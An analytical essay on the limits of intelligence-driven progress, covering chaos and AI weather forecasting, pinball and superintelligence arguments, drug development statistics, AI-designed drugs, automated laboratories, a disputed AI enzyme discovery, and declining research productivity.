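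The success of these models also shows that estimates of how much data a task needs can be badly wrong. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, cite an earlier estimate that forecasting from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. It assumed a forecaster would search them for a past day that closely matched today. Neural networks generalise from days that are not close matches, and 40 years of records were enough.

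### Do AI weather models escape chaos?

Some AI models behave as if Lorenz's limit did not exist. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared the AI model Pangu-Weather with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics. They cut the starting errors to a thousandth of their usual size. In ICON, the errors grew very fast for the first few hours and slowed to their ordinary rate after about two days. In Pangu-Weather, they grew at nearly the same slow rate as full-sized errors. After three days, the spread among Pangu-Weather's forecasts, measured by squared differences in wind speed, was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON.

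Taken literally, Pangu-Weather's behaviour would mean that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit, but Selz and Craig consider it a fault in the model. In *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested several AI models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise. Using only one starting date, Chen and colleagues found similar problems in four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts.

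Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the fault and the accuracy have the same cause. The training records leave out small, fast motions, so a network learns their average effect on the large ones without learning the rapid error growth that comes with them. Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and tiny errors grew slowly in it. In the one-hour version they grew fast, much as they do in ICON, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

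The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its errors have more chances to accumulate, which could explain part of the loss. Hassanzadeh and colleagues have better evidence from a set of equations with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones, where they controlled the data each network received. Networks given all the variables forecast the slow ones with about seven times the error of networks given only the slow ones at longer intervals. An agent that ignores detail can therefore predict better than one that tries to track it. But Pangu-Weather's best version still loses its skill after about nine days when it starts from ordinary measurements.

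### Skill found with hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the recorded weather over the following two weeks and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They repeated this many times for each forecast. The changes were about as large as typical errors in measuring the weather.

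At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less squared error on average, and all 732 improved by at least 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and adjusted over 32 days. These forecasts stayed useful, by the usual standard, for 27.5 days. They concluded that some starting states produce forecasts that stay skilful far beyond two weeks, and that small-scale errors may disturb large weather systems less than Lorenz's theory implies.

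Even if this is right, nobody can yet use it to make a forecast. To find the right starting state for 1 January, the method needs weather data from the rest of January. On 1 January, a vast number of possible starting states fit the observations about equally well, and only the later weather shows which was best. Vonich and Hakim say that identifying such states in real time remains an open problem.

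The adjustments may compensate for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the measurements. A starting state contains millions of numbers, so there are many ways to push a flawed model towards a known answer. When Vonich and Hakim put their adjusted states into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim's later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), makes this explanation more plausible. They left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. Adding about 90,000 adjustable numbers, a quarter of one per cent of the model's own total, reduced the ten-day error by about as much as changing the starting state had. If either correction works equally well, the success of one doesn't show whether the original error was in the starting state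 or the model. In a separate experiment, they fitted a different correction to GraphCast for each day of the forecast. This cut the error over ten days by 87 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from changing the starting state alone, but it also gave the method more freedom to fit the known outcome without fixing any real fault. Vonich and Hakim say this makes them less certain of their 30-day interpretation, even though the earlier result didn't use daily corrections.

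They also ran a test in which they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts too. GraphCast's gain from the new starting states then fell from 79 to 31 per cent, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21 per cent. This suggests that today's estimates of the weather contain some errors that better analysis could remove, but far fewer than the 2025 result seemed to show. Two models can share a fault, so even the smaller gain may be partly spurious.

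### Pinball and omniscience

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited. They define superintelligence more generously than usual, as a mind with any amount of cognitive ability, memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Any limit on such a mind also applies to less capable ones. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurements, and chaos can quickly amplify the remaining uncertainty to everyday size, so there are some large events that no intelligence can predict.

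In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) analyzes a ball that moves without friction on a flat table and bounces between three round disks. If the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of the expected point, it leaves at a different angle, and the gap between its actual and predicted paths widens on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 240 million and is as large as the disks. Quantum mechanics allows measurements of a heavy steel ball's position far finer than the width of an atom, but that precision would make only about ten more bounces predictable.

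AI Impacts compares three games to show how chaos limits the value of intelligence. Nearly everyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. People play chess far below the best possible level. No player can predict a long run of pinball bounces, so a superintelligence would do no better than a child.

This claim about prediction is sound, but pinball players want a high score, and skill makes a large difference to that even though prediction is so limited. Experts score many times more than beginners, partly by trapping the ball on a flipper, letting it come to rest and aiming a shot they can predict. Heninger acknowledges that players often improve by avoiding the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that control usually works this way, since only a fool gets into situations that require genius when avoiding them would work as well.

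A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a mind can be far better than people at most things without being omniscient, and that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on impossible predictions. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting people. If these arguments are right, how much chaos matters depends on how often there are plans that avoid such predictions.

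### Predicting averages

One way to avoid predicting a chaotic path is to predict an average instead. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but if its customers make a million one-euro bets on red at a wheel with 37 pockets, it can expect to keep about €27,000 and will rarely be wrong by more than about €2,000. A meteorologist can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but can be almost certain that July will be warmer than January.

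Forecasters are starting to use the slowly varying parts of the weather to predict between two weeks and two months ahead, where day-to-day forecasts fail. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to predict only these parts and ignore detail that nobody can predict at that range. The model was about as skilful as ECMWF's physics-based system, and better on several measures in weeks five and six.

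Weather records cover only a few decades, which makes slow patterns hard to learn. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used one AI model to generate over 10,000 years of artificial weather, then trained a second model on it to forecast weeks ahead in a single step. After some adaptation to real data, the second model matched ECMWF's system, and it improved with more artificial weather. The artificial weather contains no new observations, so any error in what the first model learned can carry over to the second.

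Such errors can be serious. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year. Some runs became unstable, some drifted away from a realistic climate, and some lost the seasonal cycle. Even a perfectly accurate average would be little help to someone deciding whether to evacuate a particular town on a particular day.

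### Steering instead of predicting

An agent that can act on a system while it runs may need only a short forecast. If errors double every two days and the agent measures and corrects the system once a day, an error grows by only about 40 per cent before the next correction. The agent can then keep the system on course for years without predicting more than a day ahead. The X-29, an experimental American jet of the 1980s, was too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided, so its computers corrected it up to 40 times a second.

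Steering requires a steady supply of new measurements, however. For each direction in which errors grow, a controller needs at least one bit of measurement every time the error doubles, and must receive it before the error is too large to correct. If feedback takes ten days to arrive and errors double every two days, each error grows 32-fold before the measurement reaches the controller. Steering therefore gets around the limit on prediction only for processes that the agent can observe and influence quickly enough.

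Another option is to replace the chaotic system with a predictable one. A farmer who can't forecast next month's frost can build a greenhouse. Digital circuits push each voltage back towards one of two levels, so small errors shrink instead of growing, and a computer can carry out billions of steps reliably. Engineers do this so routinely that much of the built environment is far more predictable than the weather. But replacing a system takes materials, time and permission, and nobody can replace an economy or a rival government in this way.

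### Does unpredictability protect people from a better planner?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) argue that when people and AI compete, the more intelligent agent's advantage shrinks as it plans further ahead, because the distant future is so hard to predict that extra ability makes little difference. They consider this more likely true than false, but don't claim to have proved it.

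For pure prediction, this is right only beyond some distance into the future. Suppose again that errors double every two days, and that one forecaster's predictions last 20 days. A rival who measures a thousand times more precisely can predict 40 days ahead. Both can forecast tomorrow well and neither can forecast past day 40, so the rival's advantage is largest between days 20 and 40, when only the rival's predictions are useful. If Lorenz's finite horizon applies, even this advantage may be small, because measuring a thousand times more precisely might extend the forecast by only hours.

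An advantage in achieving long-range goals can remain even when the advantage in long-range prediction disappears, because few successful long-range plans rely on a long-range forecast. For example, two companies might start at the same size, with neither able to predict the market even a year ahead. The better-run company gains an average of 1 per cent a month on the other, while luck shifts their relative size by about 5 per cent a month in either direction. After one month, the better company has a 58 per cent chance of being larger. After ten years, the chance is over 98 per cent, and the better company is typically about three times the size of its rival. Its advantage grows in proportion to time, while the effects of luck partly cancel out and grow only with the square root of time.

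In this example, a longer horizon makes ability matter more, which is the opposite of what Barak and Edelman expect. But the example assumes that both companies keep getting feedback and can respond to it, and that no single piece of bad luck can ruin either of them. Barak and Edelman's argument holds up better for a plan that depends on one irreversible move whose results appear only years later. A cleverer planner can't correct such a move, and may be little better than anyone else at predicting how it will turn out.

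How far ahead a forecaster must predict to gain an advantage also depends on the competition. An electricity trader who can predict the wind one day further ahead than other traders can make a lot of money, even though no trader can predict it more than two weeks ahead. A superintelligence could similarly gain an advantage in politics or business with forecasts that are poor but better than anyone else's. Nobody has measured a Lyapunov time for politics or business, so it is unclear how far ahead even the best forecaster could predict.

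## Evidence from medicine and automated laboratories

A new drug usually starts as a guess that changing the activity of some protein, the drug's target, would help patients. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. This work typically takes three to six years. Trials in people then run in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety, mostly in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works in up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands.

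The American trade association BIO and two data companies tracked how drugs fared in trials between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Average length | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

The four stages take 10.5 years. Only 7.9 per cent of drugs get through all of them, so about 13 enter trials for each one that reaches patients. Estimates of the cost per approved drug range from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion, and most of that pays for drugs that fail.

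Judging by these figures, intelligence could help most by predicting which drugs will work. If an AI did five years of design and laboratory work instantly, a drug that now takes 15.5 years would take 10.5, which is only about 1.5 times faster. But if an AI could tell in advance which drugs would work, the same trials would produce 13 times as many approved drugs, though no trial would finish sooner. Phase 2 trials most often fail because the drug doesn't help patients enough, which researchers rarely predict.

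### Eroom's law

Drug companies got steadily worse at turning money into medicines for 60 years. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. That is a fall of about a hundredfold. They called it Eroom's law, which is Moore's law backwards. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.)

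Meanwhile, the tools got much better. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster, and testing a collection of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper.

Some of the decline has nothing to do with knowledge. Regulators became stricter, and each new drug has to improve on a growing stock of good older drugs that are now cheap. Eroom's law therefore doesn't measure the returns to intelligence, but it does show that research output can fall even while several inputs improve vastly. That is a reason to doubt that faster screening alone will transform medicine.

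### Better tests or more tests

Scannell and Bosley's own explanation concerns predictive validity, their term for how well a test ranks drug candidates by how they would really perform. In their model, each candidate has a true quality and a test score, both following a bell curve. Predictive validity is the correlation between the two, which is zero for a useless test and one for a perfect test.

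Suppose one candidate in a hundred is good enough to become a drug, and a company takes only its highest-scoring candidate into trials. Under the model's assumptions, the chance that this candidate is good enough is as follows.

| Correlation between test and patients | 10,000 candidates tested | 100,000 candidates tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 49% | 65% |

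A company whose test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how well compounds actually work gains more by raising that correlation to 0.6 than by testing ten times as many compounds. Scannell and Bosley found that an increase of 0.1 had the same advantage over much of the range they studied, though they suspect most people in the industry would consider a change that small indistinguishable from noise. When the correlation is only 0.1, testing ten times as many compounds achieves almost nothing, because the top scorer is mostly the compound that best suits a misleading test.

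The effect compounds when a company uses several tests in a row. Scannell and Bosley work out a case in which a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. With four tests that each have a correlation of 0.9, the company screens 22 candidates for every good one it finds. With four tests at 0.3, it screens about 739, and about half of those that pass all four are not good.

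They think predictive validity has fallen over time because once a good test leads to effective treatments, companies move on to other diseases, leaving those with poor tests. This would explain why doctors in the mid-twentieth century found so many drugs with so little equipment. The doctors tried few compounds, but often tried them directly on patients, whose responses are about as valid a test as one can get.

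This explanation is plausible, but Scannell and Bosley call it a hypothesis, and they can't check it directly. Measuring a test's predictive validity would require giving people a large number of drugs, including the bad ones, so they concede that any estimate will be an educated guess at best. They also note that drug approvals rose from about 2012, which they attribute to better models of rare diseases and of certain cancers with simple genetic causes.

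If they're right, an AI that searches more molecules will run into steeply diminishing returns unless it also improves the tests. Reading the literature might not be enough to improve them. According to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, one group of industry researchers could reproduce the main findings of only six of 53 landmark cancer studies. Another group examined 57 drug projects and found major conflicts with the published data in more than two-thirds of them. Estimates like these depend on what counts as reproducing a result, but an AI that learned biology from such papers would learn many false things. Animal tests have problems too. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* describes stroke as a field where massive investment has produced no evidence that results in animals carry over to patients.

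But some evidence about people is available without waiting for a trial. People are born with genetic variants that make a protein more or less active, which is roughly what a drug does. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) found that a drug was 2.6 times more likely to get from phase 1 to approval if human genetic evidence linked its target to the disease. A superintelligence could probably learn more from genetic records than people have, but these records can't show what happens when a sick adult starts taking a drug at 60.

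### How drugs designed with AI have done in trials

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) counted results up to the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, 21 had succeeded, far above the usual rate. In phase 2, four of ten had succeeded, close to the usual rate.

We would expect this if AI had become good at chemistry but not at choosing targets. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, whereas phase 2 tests whether acting on its target helps patients. If AI raised the success rate only in phase 1, from 52 to 88 per cent, the share of drugs that succeeded at every stage would rise from about 8 to 13 per cent. But ten phase 2 results are too few to confirm this explanation, because the true phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

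Rentosertib is a better test of AI's grasp of biology, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target as well as to design the molecule. The drug blocks a protein called TNIK and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It affects about five million people, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the trial. Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to having a molecule ready for formal safety testing.

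The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China and treated them for 12 weeks (BiopharmaTrend, 2025). Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose, 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reported that side effects were about equally common in every group.

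Those averages come from about 18 patients in each group. Given how much the patients varied, the true difference could be from roughly nothing to about 240 millilitres. The effects on quality of life were "largely inconclusive", and AJMC reports that the investigators want longer trials with more patients from around the world. The result is encouraging, but many drugs have looked this good at the same stage and failed later.

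Recursion, an American company, used AI to analyse images of cells and picked out a compound, REC-994, to treat a disease of the brain's blood vessels. After 12 months of treatment, lesions appeared to be shrinking in scans of patients on the highest dose. The trend disappeared when Recursion followed the patients for longer, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025.

*AI Meets IPF*, a mid-2025 account on Springer Nature Communities by researchers behind the rentosertib trial, acknowledged that no drug discovered with AI had yet made it through clinical testing. The closest candidate since then may be zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug had clearly beaten placebo in two phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on software that simulates how molecules bind, alongside machine learning, so whether AI discovered it depends on how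 AI discovery is defined. Because its target was already well known, its success is further evidence that computers can design good molecules, but little evidence about whether they can find new biology.

### Quick measures in place of slow ones

Patients with pulmonary fibrosis mainly want to live longer and breathe more easily. Forced vital capacity is a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for these slower outcomes. Regulators have accepted it for earlier drugs against the disease, usually measured after a year of treatment. A reliable surrogate shortens every trial that uses it, and is one of the few ways to learn about the human body faster without changing how fast the body works.

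The wait also affects which drugs companies try to develop. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) compared cancers that kill quickly with those that kill slowly. One trial in men whose prostate cancer had spread followed them for a median of 12.8 months. A similar trial in men whose cancer had not spread took 9.1 years of follow-up. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and companies tend to file before trials begin, so a long trial uses up much of the time they could sell the drug without competition. Companies may also avoid long trials because they are impatient.

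Budish and colleagues found that companies ran fewer trials for cancers with longer survival, and that this pattern was much weaker in publicly funded research. Companies did not avoid long-survival blood cancers in the same way, and for these cancers regulators often accept blood counts and similar measures as surrogates for survival. From this comparison, they estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. The estimate assumes that blood cancers differ from other cancers mainly in their surrogates, which is debatable because they also differ biologically. The general result is still believable, and a company with a superintelligence would face the same limited patent term.

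A good surrogate can make drug trials much faster, as it did for HIV. Doctors can measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood within weeks, whereas an untreated infection often takes ten years to cause AIDS. In the 1990s, trials based on this blood test helped companies bring effective drug combinations to patients within a few years.

Relying on a bad surrogate can kill people. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. Every patient in the trial had already responded well to a drug, as measured by the drop in irregular beats. Within about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

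This matters more as the search becomes more powerful. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, the best of 100,000 candidates scores 4.4 standard deviations above average on the test, but its true quality averages only 2.6 above. That is still very good, but the bell-curve model assumes that the link between test and truth holds for extreme candidates as well as ordinary ones. That link failed for the two heart drugs. An AI that designs molecules to improve a surrogate as much as possible may be unusually good at finding molecules for which the link fails.

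Amodei has this problem in mind when he suggests that reliable "non-Goodhart-able" biomarkers of ageing might be the most important thing for extending human life. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people target it. To show that a blood test for ageing is reliable, researchers need to know how long the people tested lived afterwards. Blood samples frozen decades ago for other studies can provide some of this evidence. But those samples come from people who hadn't taken the new drug being evaluated, so they can't show whether a drug that improves the test result also lengthens life.

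### Automated laboratories

Robots can speed up sample handling in research. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California announced that their A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the measurements and concluded that the Berkeley laboratory had made no new materials. They thought the software, which identified each product by how it scattered X-rays, had often been wrong. In many cases it seemed to have mistaken a known compound with randomly mixed atoms for a new one with the same atoms in a regular order. The Berkeley team accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but maintained that the laboratory had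 shown what automation could do. The robots did make powders quickly, but the dispute was about whether anyone had identified them correctly. Misidentifications can build up fast in a laboratory that uses each result to choose its next experiment.

Claims about more recent systems have been more modest and easier to check. In 2025 a group led by Milad Abolhasani at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in liquid flowing through a narrow tube. Earlier versions mixed the ingredients, waited for the reaction to settle and took one measurement. The new version keeps changing the mixture and measures it every half second, which yields at least ten times as much data in the same time. The crystals don't form any faster, but the laboratory now collects data during the time it used to spend waiting.

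In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for a robotic laboratory in six rounds of about 6,000 each, and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40 per cent. A few very large batches suited this problem well because the ingredients were known in advance and the task was to find the best proportions. The companies didn't measure how long skilled people would have taken with the same robots, so it's unclear from the result how much of the gain came from the AI.

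Automation mostly makes experiments cheaper and lets researchers run more of them at once, so neither kind of laboratory would shorten a study by much if it has to wait for a mouse to grow old.

The frequently quoted claim that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials after they began using AI should be ignored. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the claim in a paper he circulated in 2024. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

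### The disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic announced the first result from its own biology laboratory on 23 September 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. About 950 software agents running on its AI model, Claude, searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look, work that would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

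One agent noticed an odd string of short DNA repeats next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Similar repeats in bacteria led biologists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. One of the two genes encodes the enzyme, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, and the other encodes an unknown protein. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains, so Anthropic's claim is about the wider system, especially the repeats and the second protein.

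A group at the University of Copenhagen has questioned how independent the discovery was. According to the Irish Times article *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group says it had studied the system for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched its own work. Anthropic denies that the discovery came from the group's research.

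If the group's work did reach the agents, the finding is little evidence of what Claude can discover. Even if Anthropic is right, the AI's 21 hours aren't comparable to four years' work, because they cover a search through existing data. A group that spends four years on a biological system normally spends much of that time on experiments, and Anthropic still doesn't know what the system does. The company's first experiments, which human scientists carried out, suggest that the system might be programmable in the way CRISPR is, but other scientists have not yet reviewed the results. A team at Stanford University independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times. When several groups make similar findings at around the same time, each has probably brought the discovery forward by a few years at most.

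The search was still fast. If "weeks or months" means four weeks to three months, the agents were about 30 to 100 times faster than an expert. This supports the view that archives hold a good deal that nobody has noticed. But reading an archive can't take the work much further, because the next question is what the system is for.

### Could biology go ten times faster?

Anthropic built the laboratory partly to test Amodei's forecast that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments and directs robots or people to run them, so the usual objection that AI can only analyse data doesn't apply.

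Amodei's estimate depends on his view that more than half of progress in biology comes from a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, most of them new ways to measure or change living things. His examples include better microscopes, genome sequencing, CRISPR and messenger-RNA vaccines. He argues that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, and most of the rest of biology would follow. He gives three reasons to think that talent is what's missing.

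His first reason is that a few researchers make most of these discoveries, and often the same people make several. He suggests that success would look more like a random search if long experiments were the main obstacle. Frederick Sanger, for example, won two Nobel Prizes, one for working out how to read the sequence of a protein and one for reading DNA. Karl Deisseroth led the development of optogenetics, which controls nerve cells with light, and then of CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent. Ed Boyden also worked on optogenetics and later invented a way to see more detail in tissue by making it swell.

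This counts against pure luck. But a famous discovery also brings a scientist more money, better students and earlier access to new results, which make a second discovery more likely. Deisseroth and Boyden developed optogenetics together, and Feng Zhang, a pioneer of gene editing with CRISPR, was a student in Deisseroth's laboratory. So part of what looks like talent may be the advantage of working in the right laboratory. Skilled researchers may also succeed more often because they choose better experiments. That is a real return to intelligence, but it doesn't shorten the experiments themselves.

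The second reason is that people could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. Amodei's main example is the 25-year delay before anyone used CRISPR to edit genes. This example supports him less than the length of the delay suggests, because the biologists in Japan who noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987 had no way of knowing what they did.

The clue to CRISPR's function was in the stretches of DNA between the repeats, which match the DNA of viruses that attacked the bacterium's ancestors. Noticing the match required the sequences of those viruses, and very few were available in 1987. When the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica compared about 4,500 of these stretches with DNA databases in 2003, only 88 resembled a known sequence. About two-thirds of those 88 matched viruses or other invading DNA, which was enough for him to guess that CRISPR was an immune system. Journals rejected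 his paper for over a year, and it was published in 2005.

The rest of the work on CRISPR required experiments. After confirming its immune role in 2007, biologists found that it uses RNA as a guide, cuts DNA, and needs a second piece of RNA to work. In 2012 they reprogrammed it to cut DNA of their choice, and by January 2013 they had used it to edit human cells.

If a superintelligence had spotted the viral matches in 2002 and then needed five six-month rounds of experiments, gene editing would have arrived around the end of 2004, about eight years early. That would have been very valuable, but the path from the first observation in 1987 would still have taken about 17 years instead of 25. Most of those 17 years were spent waiting for other people to sequence more DNA. A superintelligence in 1987 might also have invented faster sequencing machines, but building and using them would have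 taken time.

Amodei also says that a lack of support delays many discoveries, and gives the inventor of messenger-RNA vaccines as an example. Mojica's rejected paper is another. AI might help a lot here, since an AI doesn't need a journal editor's approval before it starts the next experiment, though it does need funding.

The third and weakest reason is that successful projects are often cheap or began as afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. People remember the cheap projects that worked and forget the far larger number that didn't, so we can't conclude from the successes alone that cheap projects do better. Many of the successes also relied on something expensive. Mojica needed only a computer and patience, but he was searching databases that governments had spent a great deal to fill. AlphaFold depended on decades of measurements by other laboratories.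 Genome sequencing, one of Amodei's own examples, received billions of dollars of public money.

The evidence supports high returns to intelligence in biology, but not clearly tenfold ones. CRISPR's history doesn't refute Amodei's tenfold estimate, because he is predicting a faster rate of discovery, and researchers can raise the rate by pursuing more projects at once even if each one takes as long as before. But his window is only five to ten years. A project that takes 17 years from scratch won't finish in that time, though one that starts where CRISPR stood in 2002, with the crucial data already in a database and only a few rounds of experiments left, could finish in two or three years. The forecast therefore depends on how many discoveries are now at that stage. Amodei guesses there are hundreds, but nobody has counted them. The enzyme system may turn out to be one.

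Discoveries then have to become treatments. Britain approved the first medicine based on CRISPR, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder, in November 2023, almost 11 years after researchers first used CRISPR to edit human cells. At that pace, a discovery made at the start of Amodei's decade would reach patients after the decade had ended. He expects drugs to take about a year instead, as Moderna's vaccine did, because he thinks trials are slow mainly when drugs barely work.

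How far this holds for other diseases depends on how soon the benefit shows. Suppose a trial gives 10,000 older people a pill to prevent a form of dementia that affects one in a hundred of them each year, and gives another 10,000 a placebo. If the pill prevented every case, there would be about 100 cases on placebo and none on the pill after one year, and the trial could end. If it prevented a fifth of cases, there would be about 100 cases against 80, a difference that could easily be chance. So a much better drug would make the trial much shorter. But in Alzheimer's disease, damaging proteins start to build up in the brain some 20 years before symptoms appear. If a pill worked only at that early stage, it would be too late to help anyone who fell ill in the trial's first year, and both groups would have about the same number of cases however good the pill was.

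## Evidence from the economics of research

In many fields besides medicine, a given amount of research now brings less progress than it used to. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured this for computer chips, crops, medical research, individual companies and the whole American economy. In almost every case, research effort had risen steeply over several decades, but technology was improving no faster than before.

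### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as

research productivity = percentage improvement per year / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is total research spending, including equipment and materials, divided by the average earnings of men with university degrees. This is the number of such men the money could have hired. Less able researchers earn less, so they count for less.

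Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity stays constant, which would let a fixed number of researchers keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. The table gives some results from the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). For the whole economy, improvement means growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain.

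| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
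| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

Chips are the best-known case. Moore's law held throughout the period, but by the end each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. The multiple depends on which companies' spending is counted, and ranges from 8 under Bloom and colleagues' narrowest industry-wide definition to 26 under their broadest.

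Research productivity across the US economy halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. The data on individual companies are less precise, but on average a company needed about 15 times as many researchers as 30 years earlier to achieve the same growth. The blog Nintil notes that Böing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar decline.

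Cotton is an exception to the decline on the wider measure, and cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial then fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas get easier to find before they get harder to find.

### Objections to the measure

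The most basic objection is to measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper, called exponential growth an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, the next one adds about 32 million times as many transistors as the first did, so it would be strange if it didn't take more researchers. If we count transistors added per researcher, productivity in the chip industry rose well over 100,000-fold.

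An OECD essay makes the same point with a simplified example from farming. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. This was an annual gain of 1.5 per cent at the start and 1 per cent by the end. Research productivity therefore fell by a third when measured by the percentage growth in yields, but didn't change when measured by the number of bushels added.

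The better measure depends on the question. Bloom and colleagues accept that their paper's title might have been more accurate if it had been about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages are the right measure for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because the forecast is that growth rates will rise.

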